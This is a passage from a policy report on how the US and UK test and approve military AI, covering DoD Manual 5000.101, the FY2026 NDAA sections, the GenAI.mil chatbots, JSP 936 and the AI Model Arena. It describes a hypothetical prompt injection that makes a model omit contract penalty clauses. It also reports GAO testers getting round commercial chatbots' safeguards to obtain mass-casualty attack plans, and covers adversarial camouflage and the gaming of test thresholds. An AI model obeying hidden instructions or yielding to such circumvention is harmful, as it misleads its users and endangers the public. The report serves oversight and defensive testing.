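*DoD Manual 5000.101* sets the firmest requirements for adversarial testing, as part of live fire testing. Live fire testing examines whether a system can survive an attack and, for a weapon, whether it can destroy its target. For AI systems, these tests must include data poisoning, evasion (deceiving the model), extraction, and "interrogation" (questioning a system to get information out of it). Testers must also consider the weak points that AI adds through its data, models and sensors.

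Several other requirements would help a red team. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, with unfamiliar examples and allowance for faulty inputs. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers must automate as much as possible, including security tests. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, which was the purpose of the trial with the sergeants.

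Yet the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. For now, it covers a model that spots tanks in drone footage but not the spare-parts assistant. It also requires test plans to account for hallucinations, even though it excludes the kind of AI best known for them.

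The exclusion is harder to justify now than it was two years ago, because it affects some of the most widely used AI systems. In 2024, a manual that required testers to use methods nobody trusted might have produced a lot of paperwork and little knowledge. Assistants excluded from the AI manual must still follow general rules on software and security testing, and Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the department has added a manual on cyber testing during development. A good red team could use these rules to justify a test for prompt injection, but a hurried team would find it easier to leave the test out.

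CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit for generative AI, two days after *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect. A programme manager could use the toolkit to identify the spare-parts assistant's weakness, but the toolkit is only advice, so it doesn't oblige anyone to delay the assistant because of that weakness.

### Which guidance is still in force?

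CSIAC's slides listed the manual as part of current policy in mid-2025, and DoD CIO's online library now lists the AI cybersecurity guide under the department's new name. The guidebook and the CDAO frameworks were never binding, so the only question about them is whether anyone still uses them.

All of these documents may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the department to bring its policies into line and review them every year. The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security and its attached guidance. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

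The memorandum also orders standardised methods for testing AI used in national security, and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to produce both. The drafts go to White House officials for review, and the testing methods may be classified, so the department could have met the deadline without publishing anything. If the new methods cover generative AI, they could fill the main gap in *DoD Manual 5000.101*.

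### What Congress ordered

The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year has three sections that bear on the spare-parts assistant.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team from across the Pentagon, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards and testing procedures. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use and create a process for reviewing and approving uses. The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system against the framework.

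The definition of a major system is fairly narrow. At least 500 people in the department must use the system each year, and it must affect an important information system. If only 300 supply sergeants used the spare-parts assistant, the department wouldn't have to assess it, even if mistakes could ground a fleet of helicopters. The definition also excludes undeployed systems still in development or testing, so the compulsory assessment may come after fielding. However, the team must also write guidelines for models the department is considering.

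Section 1533 requires the department to assess a system and brief Congress, but it doesn't specify any consequence, such as withdrawal, for a system that does badly. It doesn't mention red teaming, though the team responsible for the testing procedures could include it.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) addresses a red team's concerns more directly. It requires a department-wide AI security policy that covers threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model tampering and data leaks, and sets standards for testing and monitoring. Congress also wanted a separate review of current security practices, including gaps in the department's defences and the risks of unauthorised AI software. Under such a policy, the red team that tested the spare-parts assistant could cite a binding rule on prompt injection, which *DoD Manual 5000.101* doesn't provide.

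U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for companies that build, store or host AI for the military, and to put it into their contracts. The framework must cover theft, tampering, poisoned data and disloyal staff, and its strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The section also covers software used to evaluate whether an AI system is trustworthy, so a company that hosted a red team's tools might have to protect those as well. But Congress told the department to weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development, which gives contractors an argument for lighter rules.

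According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the department is supposed to add the new framework to its existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. But the Pentagon suspended the scheme's next phase on 13 July 2026 and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The department could still use its ordinary purchasing rules, but the suspension makes it harder to predict when contractors will face the new requirements.

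### Were the deadlines met?

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Deadline | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment team (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 | No announcement found |
| AI security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | No published policy found |
| Progress report on contractor security (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | Goes to congressional committees |
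| Review of AI security (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | No published report found |
| Offices to lead on particular uses of AI (section 1533) | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment framework (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of major systems (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

No public source confirms that the Pentagon met any of the four deadlines that have passed, but it could have met three of the requirements through private meetings and reports to Congress. The lack of a public security policy is more suspicious, because people throughout the department would have to follow such a policy, and the Pentagon normally publishes unclassified rules of that kind. The policy could still be classified, or restricted to staff and contractors.

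The CDAO has a large part in this work but may lack the people to do it. It has had trouble with staffing and with getting other offices to work together, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Natalie Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That month the department counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the office. The armed services and agencies are supposed to do most of the detailed work, but three people could hardly check whether they had done it.

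The CDAO is also in an awkward position, because it is responsible both for speeding up the use of AI and for leading the team that will decide how to assess it. In August 2025 it began reporting to the official in charge of research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. That official also reviews test plans for major programmes during development. This arrangement could bring developers and testers together earlier, as the guidebook recommends, but one official now has to weigh delays against test results before the matter reaches the department's leaders.

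On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that, in GAO's account, stressed speed and set new timelines for development. Lieutenant Sean Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, contrasts its 30-day target for "AI Model Parity", meaning access to the newest commercial models, with the binding requirements of the defence act. The common assessment framework is due almost 17 months after the strategy, so if the department meets both deadlines, it will have brought in many new models before it finishes deciding how to assess them.

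### Is there a pass mark?

These documents don't seem to set a department-wide maximum attack success rate or minimum accuracy. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires testers to report measures such as accuracy, but each programme defines the performance it needs. The AI cybersecurity guide leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. Individual programmes may well have their own limits, some of them probably secret. The framework due in June 2027 could include the first common limits, since section 1533 calls for performance standards.

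The Federation of American Scientists has proposed standard safety thresholds for AI that the department buys, along with red teaming before deployment. With fixed limits, companies would know what they had to achieve and the department could compare products. The limits would also help authorising officials resist pressure to approve a system. If the Army had agreed on a maximum failure rate of 1% before a test, for example, an official whose commander wanted the system next week would find it much harder to justify accepting 3%.

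A single number can be misleading, though. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that technical measures of performance may not match how well a system works in operations (CNAS, 2025). For example, the spare-parts assistant became much safer when it lost permission to change the records, but its model still proposed a false entry in 3% of the new attacks, the same rate as before.

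A company could also meet a threshold by adding easy tests instead of repairing the system. Six of the red team's 200 new attacks succeeded. If the company added 400 old attacks that the assistant already resisted, it could report six successes out of 600 and meet a 1% limit. To prevent this, the department would have to specify the set of attacks as well as the limit, and keep the set secret. Whenever it brought in new attacks, that year's results would become hard to compare with the previous year's.

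Even when everyone is honest, a system that meets the requirement can fail its test by chance. Suppose testers must be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. The simplest way to show this is to run about 300 independent attacks with no successes. But a system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass that test only about 22% of the time. With 2,000 attacks and up to 12 successes allowed, the same system would pass about 79% of the time, while one exactly at the limit would pass only about 4% of the time. A pass mark therefore needs a test plan and enough money to carry it out.

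A single limit for all systems would also make little sense, because a 1% failure rate might be fine for an assistant that suggests canteen menus but far too high for one that orders ammunition. For the most dangerous actions, it is better to remove the system's permission to take them than to set an acceptable failure rate.

These objections apply more to a universal number than to thresholds in general. Section 1533 already calls for levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use, and programmes could set their own limits before testing starts. The Army might decide that the spare-parts assistant may never change a record without a person's approval, and that sergeants must catch at least 95% of false proposals. In the example they caught 90%, and the authorising official could defend fielding the assistant at two depots if no limit had been agreed in advance. The 95% limit would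 require the Army to send the assistant back to the developers or explain in writing why it had changed its mind.

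## What testing came before Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok reached US troops?

Since 31 August 2026, American troops have been able to choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon certified all three to hold sensitive unclassified data, but this certification is little evidence of whether their answers are correct or whether they resist jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to a former official, the National Security Agency (NSA) also looks for weaknesses, but the Pentagon's announcement of ChatGPT's launch contains no adversarial test results.

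### The wait for ChatGPT

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini as its only tool. At the time, 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* said the portal appeared to be a custom interface for Gemini that could take some sensitive data but nothing classified. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials promised ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon follow.

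| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini, and the Pentagon agrees at about the same time to add Grok |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI announces a custom ChatGPT for the portal, and work on it begins that month |
| 16 June 2026 | The press reports that OpenAI expects to launch in early July |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government go live |

OpenAI announced the military version of ChatGPT in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the July estimate. The military version therefore arrived about eight weeks later than estimated and almost seven months after the announcement.

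Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* refers to "months of security testing", but some of that time must have gone into building the system. The article doesn't explain why the launch was delayed, so the delay alone is weak evidence that the testing was thorough. Testers may have found something that OpenAI had to fix, but a shortage of computers or slow approval could also have held up the launch.

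Press reports give even less detail about Grok. On the day Grok went live, Nextgov was still reporting that the Pentagon had not announced a formal deployment.

Claude never joined the portal, reportedly because of a dispute over contract terms rather than a red team's findings. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that a federal judge found illegal in late August, according to Vincent.

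### Who builds the system and who attacks it

A former defence official who was involved in such tests told Nextgov that preparing a model for the portal is "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, builds what the official called the environment. To do this, it finds enough computing power, keeps track of users and their security conditions, compiles the data the model will use, and anticipates what people will ask. The NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

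This resembles the network red teaming that the NSA has done since the 1980s, except that the model is now also a possible intruder. But the official, who spoke anonymously, did not say what the NSA tried on any of the three products or what it found.

The official's account is also more about the environment than the model. An officer might upload a contractor's proposal that contains a hidden instruction to leave the penalty clauses out of any summary. If ChatGPT Mil follows the instruction, the officer gets a misleading summary, even though nobody has broken into the environment and no data has left it. The NSA may have tested for this, but the official didn't mention it.

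### What Impact Level 5 certifies

The Pentagon uses "Impact Levels" to decide which data a cloud service may hold. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent, and Levels 6 and 7 apply to classified networks. The Department of War announced that it had accredited ChatGPT Mil at Level 5 for controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which the government must still protect, such as many personnel records.

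The main benefit of GenAI.mil is its separation from the public product. OpenAI promised to keep data on GenAI.mil in the government's environment and not to use it to train its public or commercial models. A clerk who pastes a unit's travel plans into an ordinary chatbot has no such protection.

An inspector can certify the environment a model runs in without examining the model itself, and an authorisation to operate leaves a similar gap.

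| Question | What Level 5 accreditation settles |
|---|---|
| May staff enter sensitive unclassified documents? | Yes, they may |
| May staff enter secret documents? | No, these need a higher level |
| Will a summary include every important point? | Nothing |
| Will the model obey an instruction hidden in a document? | Nothing |
| May staff use the model to help choose targets? | Nothing |

The Pentagon's launch announcement lists planning among the uses of ChatGPT Mil. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the announcement didn't specify whether this included military planning, intelligence analysis or targeting. When asked, a Pentagon official replied only that the portal's tools had Level 5 certification. This didn't answer the question, because the certification is a rule about data and doesn't determine what people may do with that data.

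OpenAI has a separate agreement with the Pentagon that limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions made without a human. NOTUS found nothing in the announcement to show whether those limits apply to ChatGPT Mil. Officials from both sides told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, which is reassuring but easier to abandon than a written rule.

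### Which test results are public?

The Department of War did not mention adversarial testing in its announcement of ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI had promised safeguards in both the model and the platform but gave no figures on how often they work. The NSA may have written a full report, and it would have good reason to keep successful attacks secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts and successes.

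The closest public evidence is about commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in Gray Swan's contest, for example, but the military portal may use a newer Gemini, with filters that the contest left out. The contest result is a good reason to test the military version, but it doesn't show how that version would perform.

More than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by the end of August, according to NOTUS, so even rare failures matter. If a tenth of them sent ten prompts each in a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies would happen about 170 times that day. A test of a few thousand prompts before launch would probably not have revealed it.

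Testing the portal before launch could not have covered the agents that staff keep building on it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* quotes Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, as saying that people had built 100,000 agents there in about two weeks. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Software could do some of the checking, but Glassman didn't describe any checks.

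### The dispute over independent testing

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued for independent assessment in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened. The Pentagon had just signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Khlaaf said testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. Judging by the models' published results, she thought they would probably fall short of the standards for critical military work. An independent assessor would check the companies' claims and make sure nobody had compromised any part of the system.

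Her example was Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf blamed a change the company's own staff had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. If she is right, a vendor can change how a model behaves without retraining it, so the Pentagon would need to retest whenever a vendor changed those instructions or supplied a new model.

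Khlaaf was discussing contracts for "critical national security challenges", and accepted that some research projects might not need such checks. Much of the work on GenAI.mil is paperwork, so her argument applies less strongly there. But an OpenAI official told Nextgov that military logisticians might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. A mistake there could leave a helicopter without a filter, as in the earlier example of the spare-parts assistant.

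DISA and the NSA may already meet part of Khlaaf's demand, since neither works for the AI companies. But both belong to the department that wants to use the tools, and the former official described them as checking security rather than whether the answers were good enough for the job.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that many of the Pentagon's old barriers to AI were long overdue for removal, but that the department has not built enough to replace them. The January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive parts of the department's own testing manual, but not the assessments that Congress ordered in section 1533.

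ChatGPT Mil took almost seven months, but DISA had to build a new environment for it, so that time can't fairly be compared with the strategy's 30-day target for new models. Putting an updated model into an existing environment should be much quicker. Testers would still have to check the model's behaviour, and the 30 days would have to cover both their work and any repairs by the developers.

The White House's June memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry object that it assigns no office or money to the work. They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, though figures that old are probably a poor guide to the models now on the portal. Their argument about trust is less dated. Operators may believe a fluent answer too readily, but they may also stop using a model after it fails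 in ways nobody warned them about, so a rushed launch could eventually slow adoption.

An official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" so that it could deploy new capabilities faster than its adversaries could adapt. Glassman also pointed to workload, telling DefenseScoop that the department had lost good people through a resignation programme and that the war with Iran had added to the work of those who stayed. One short-handed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him it was its best in five years. He acknowledged that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for such gains.

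A story about one report, judged by the people who produced it, is weak evidence. A better argument for speed is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's June 2026 warning, reported by NOTUS, about "shadow AI", unauthorised tools that could leak data. If staff will use chatbots anyway, they may put more sensitive data into public services each month they lack an approved one. This is a good reason to launch a basic paperwork tool quickly. It is a weaker reason to rush out agents that can change records, and it doesn't justify leaving test figures out of the announcement.

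### Fewer testers, more vendors

According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf also told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved DOT&E, its independent testing office. In June 2025, a House committee asked Hegseth to explain the cuts. They left fewer people who could have checked the GenAI.mil portal without answering to the officials promoting it. They don't prove that fewer people tested the portal, because DOT&E mainly oversees the testing of weapons and other major systems.

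The office overseeing the responsible use of AI was also short of staff. Kane and Chaudhry say that the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on 1 May, and that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match. Those networks are separate from GenAI.mil, and mistakes on them could be more serious because the department intends the models to support operational decisions.

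### An outside test of the commercial versions

GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. Testers posed as malicious users and asked for help planning attacks that would kill many people or damage the economy. Every model's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the testers got around them with common techniques. Each model produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information in them wasn't new, but the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

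GAO's tests almost certainly did not include the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, which reached the portal only on 31 August. The military version of Gemini was already in use, but GAO describes the four systems it tested as among the most used AI platforms, which suggests they were the ordinary public versions. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that the auditors chose the four based on usage statistics.

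The results may still matter to the military because its versions could share the same underlying models and weaknesses. The safeguards on those versions could be stricter, or they could be looser so that soldiers can ask about explosives. An attacker would also need an account on GenAI.mil, and the department tracks its users, which should discourage some misuse.

GAO succeeded on all four models, which shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often they do. It tested only deliberate misuse, although a soldier is more likely to be harmed by a wrong answer or a hidden instruction. GAO published its results without revealing a method of attack by labelling the models A to D and describing the plans only in outline. The Pentagon could report its own tests in the same way.

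### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

A bill from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about their weaknesses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

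| What a company would have to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights | 72 hours after discovering it |
| Report a material weakness or worrying behaviour in a model | Seven days after discovering that the issue is material |
| Certify that its earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without being prompted. Some of this would be very useful to a military red team. If a company reported that a new kind of hidden instruction worked on its commercial model, the team could try the same attack on the military version that week.

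The seven-day reporting period starts only when the company finds that a problem is material, so a company that took three months to decide would still have a week to report it. The regulations could close this gap by defining "material", for example as any attack that makes an agent take a forbidden action. The $100 million threshold also needs a clear definition. The four contracts from 2025 were worth *up to* $200 million each, so a company might fall below the threshold if the Pentagon counted only the money it had spent.

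Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the bill would require red teaming or an independent assessment. The bill would give the Pentagon more of the information that the companies already have, so a company that tested less might have less to report. It would not meet Khlaaf's demand for someone to check the companies' claims.

Gillibrand had proposed the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), introduced on 2 June. According to her office, that bill went further by requiring an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve "high-consequence" AI, including systems that support lethal targeting, in writing before operational use. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note by the law firm Wiley, describes a separate draft that would set up a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents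 and protect service members and contractors who report them.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of further action on the October bill, which will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. A similar rule could become law through the annual defence bill instead. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes a provision he worked on for that bill, which would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider threats. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), but the final bill is not yet law.

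## How does Britain test and approve military AI?

Britain's Ministry of Defence has one directive, JSP 936, for most of its AI, including the chatbots that the Pentagon's binding test manual leaves out. Riskier systems need approval from more senior people, and the riskiest may go to a minister. Projects must produce evidence that their systems are robust and secure, but the directive never mentions red teams. The ministry doesn't appear to have published test results for any system.

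### What JSP 936 covers

A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets rules for all of British defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the first part of JSP 936 and contains the orders, while a second part is meant to contain guidance. The published text is version 1.1, from November 2024, and doesn't list what changed from version 1.0. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, which made one due by about November 2026.

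The directive applies to software that spots objects in surveillance footage, suggests courses of action to commanders or uses a large language model for personnel work. It exempts search engines, predictive text on phones and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, as long as their output carries little risk. The exemption therefore depends on how a tool is used. Copilot is exempt when a clerk uses it to tidy the minutes of a meeting, but probably not when an officer uses it to summarise reports of enemy movements.

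The directive uses "must" for orders and "should" for advice, but even the orders are somewhat flexible. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to comply with it were still in development. A project that can't meet a requirement has to assess and manage the extra risk.

### Who signs off

Officials give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, based on how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. The ministry's ethical principles include reliability, robustness and security, so a successful prompt injection could raise the rating.

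| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Suppose the Army wants a model that finds armoured vehicles in drone footage, with an analyst checking each sighting before anyone acts on it. The rating depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If officials assume the analyst will catch most errors, they might rate the risk as moderate, and the Army could approve the model itself. If a trial showed that tired analysts accept nine in ten of the model's mistakes, the rating might rise to major and the decision would move up a level. Without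 that trial, the Army could approve a system that needed approval from a higher level, so testing the safeguards is as important as testing the model.

The directive also singles out AI that contributes to the use of force and AI in novel or contentious roles. Such projects must go to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough. Staff must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Somebody has to decide that the behaviour is unacceptable, so the withdrawal is not automatic.

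### What evidence a project needs

Each system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work. For the vehicle-spotting model, that might be European farmland in daylight, seen from 100 to 500 metres up. The project must show that the model works across this range, including at the edges, such as dusk. It must also show that the model behaves safely outside the range. Over a snowfield, for example, the model might warn the analyst that it is unreliable there instead of reporting no vehicles.

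Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and an independent team uses the verification data to check the model. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a model lose abilities it had learned. If the ministry buys a civilian drone that uses AI, it must work out how military use differs and test whether performance drops.

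The project must analyse reasonable security threats, including threats to its data and suppliers. The analysis must cover poisoned training data and misleading inputs, such as a patterned net that makes a tank look like a barn. The project must then add safeguards and tell the risk owner about any remaining known weaknesses.

A project could probably meet some of these security requirements with a written study of how an enemy might attack, without anyone trying the attacks. That is a serious gap, because a written study covers only the attacks its writers think of and doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop them. The orders to demonstrate safe behaviour are harder to meet this way. The public version of JSP 936 replaces references to internal policies with a placeholder, so an unpublished rule may require red teaming.

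JSP 936 has no general pass mark. Each project sets its own performance targets. Where AI replaces people or older software, the project may argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. This is a sensible test if someone has measured how often human planners made mistakes, but it could miss weaknesses that human planners don't have. A software planner might make fewer mistakes than a person on an ordinary day and still send a convoy the wrong way because of a hidden instruction that a person would never have seen.

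The Defence AI Centre, which supports AI work across the ministry, has since published a handbook for the people who build these systems. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook contains templates for "model cards", short records of a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and calls for "system cards" that do the same for the whole system. If a red team found that analysts miss most of a model's mistakes, it could record this on the system card, since the model card covers only the model.

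### A contractor that breaks AI

A British company, Advai, has done some of the work that a standing red team might do. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new technology, began paying Advai in 2020 to develop attacks and defences for models that interpret images or language, according to DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*. Advai then worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) on printed patterns that deceive cameras, much like the physical attacks planned for SABER. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, said that a drone might mistake a van for a tree or fail to detect a vehicle.

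Sully also claimed that Advai can design patterns without seeing inside the model, as an enemy would usually have to, and can make them resemble existing patterns. An analyst who sees a van covered in bright swirls will suspect a trick, but ordinary-looking camouflage might deceive both the model and the analyst.

The published account contains no success rates, distances or weather conditions, and doesn't name the models that Advai attacked. DASA was also promoting its own investment. The account is good evidence that Advai did the work, but readers can learn little from it about how well the patterns perform outdoors.

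Hiring a company gives the ministry access to specialists whom the armed forces might struggle to keep. But a contractor attacks only what its contract covers, and nobody has to retest a system after an update unless someone pays for another test.

### How the AI Model Arena compares suppliers

Advai also built the AI Model Arena, with the Defence AI Centre and a government fund that invests in security technology. The Ministry of Defence uses the platform to compare rival suppliers' models before deciding which to pursue. The ministry announced it in November 2025 in *Launching the AI Model Arena*, and the centre planned to assess up to 100 models at once in four categories.

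| Category | What testers might ask about the vehicle-spotting model |
|---|---|
| Performance | How many vehicles does it find, and how many false alarms does it raise? |
| Reliability | Does it behave consistently in normal conditions? |
| Robustness | Does it still do so at the edge of its range, such as at dusk? |
| Security | Does it still do so when someone tries to deceive it? |

Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, explains the process from Advai's side. The company first designs tests with the part of the ministry that needs the model. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common interface, every model goes through the same tests, and the results appear on a leaderboard. This avoids comparing success rates that different teams measured in different ways. But using the same attacks on every model means they can't be adapted to each one, as a red team would do.

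The Arena selects candidates but doesn't approve systems for use. The Ministry of Defence places it before the "more comprehensive testing" that precedes deployment. The winner of a large contest is often partly lucky, which is one reason to keep these stages separate. For example, if 100 models each have a true failure rate of 5% and each face 200 attacks, the luckiest will typically fail about three times, a measured rate of only 1.5%, assuming failures are independent. In a second set of attacks, its measured rate would probably move back towards 5%.

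The ministry also expects the Arena's approach to eventually provide "the same insight as more intensive review techniques", but faster. That seems unlikely if the Arena tests only the model and not the rest of the drone or the people who use it. Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money, but this is the seller's estimate and no worked comparison supports it.

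### Has the Arena opened?

The Arena opened in March 2026 as planned, according to *AI in defence* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It was in use by 3 September, when the Ministry of Defence published its *UK4 Notice* inviting suppliers to compete to provide computer vision for a swarm of autonomous drones operating over land. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a listing on a tender-tracking site, values the competition at £2.5 million.

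According to the published timetable, the first stage ran from 16 September to 11 October. Suppliers who got through were to spend the second half of October working with military users on more realistic data, and a third stage is due in early 2027. The notice calls for strong performance at detecting military objects. It doesn't mention hostile testing or how much weight security will carry, although the ministry planned to explain its methods to suppliers at a separate session.

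There seem to be no public results from the Arena as of early December 2026. This isn't surprising for the drone competition, since evaluation of the second stage was due to start only after 30 October. The ministry could eventually publish how many models passed each stage and the range of scores, much as Gray Swan did for its contest.

The competition's sponsor, a new taskforce with £100 million that reports directly to the head of the armed forces, has a strong incentive to move fast. It will measure success by "operational advantage delivered", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. A fragile drone swarm would not provide much advantage for long, but a weakness that only an enemy would exploit might not show up until a war.

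### How far practice has followed the rules

Each of 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure it follows JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises what these officers reported in their first year. It describes the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority weren't yet using AI.

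The senior officers check that their organisations have procedures and that someone qualified is following them, but they don't test or certify systems themselves. Finding qualified people was the biggest problem in every officer's statement. Some organisations relied on technical experts who helped with this work on top of their main jobs. The ministry says this worked well for a few projects but won't be enough as the use of AI grows.

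The evidence for progress is fairly weak because the organisations were reporting on themselves. Their statements must be backed by evidence that an auditor could check, but the public summary includes none of that evidence. It contains no test results and no count of systems delayed or rejected, and it refers to "the report's recommendations" without listing them.

A June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including deciding how much evidence is enough, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow worked from the directive's text, so their paper is better evidence of where projects might get stuck than of how often they do.

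Everyday office use gets less scrutiny. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. JSP 936 requires documents made with AI to be clearly labelled, but the rule may not cover low-risk office tools. Without a central record, the ministry can't easily find every policy paper affected by a faulty tool.

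### Can the ministry judge what it buys?

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the American think tank CSIS, argues that the Ministry of Defence has sped up buying without gaining enough ability to judge what it buys. Since April 2026, the ministry has been able to buy software and AI through a three-month route. It previously took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. Its commercial staff have a course called "How to buy AI", but Cooke thinks current training can't keep up with the purchases ahead.

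Cooke wants the Arena to have permanent funding and a defined way to pass its results to the people who monitor a system in service. At present, a supplier's scores might show that a model is weak at dusk without the unit that later flies the drone ever being told. The ministry also hasn't published how much evidence is enough at each risk level. If one supplier of a "major" risk system submits the results of 300 attacks and another submits 30,000, neither can know whether it has done enough.

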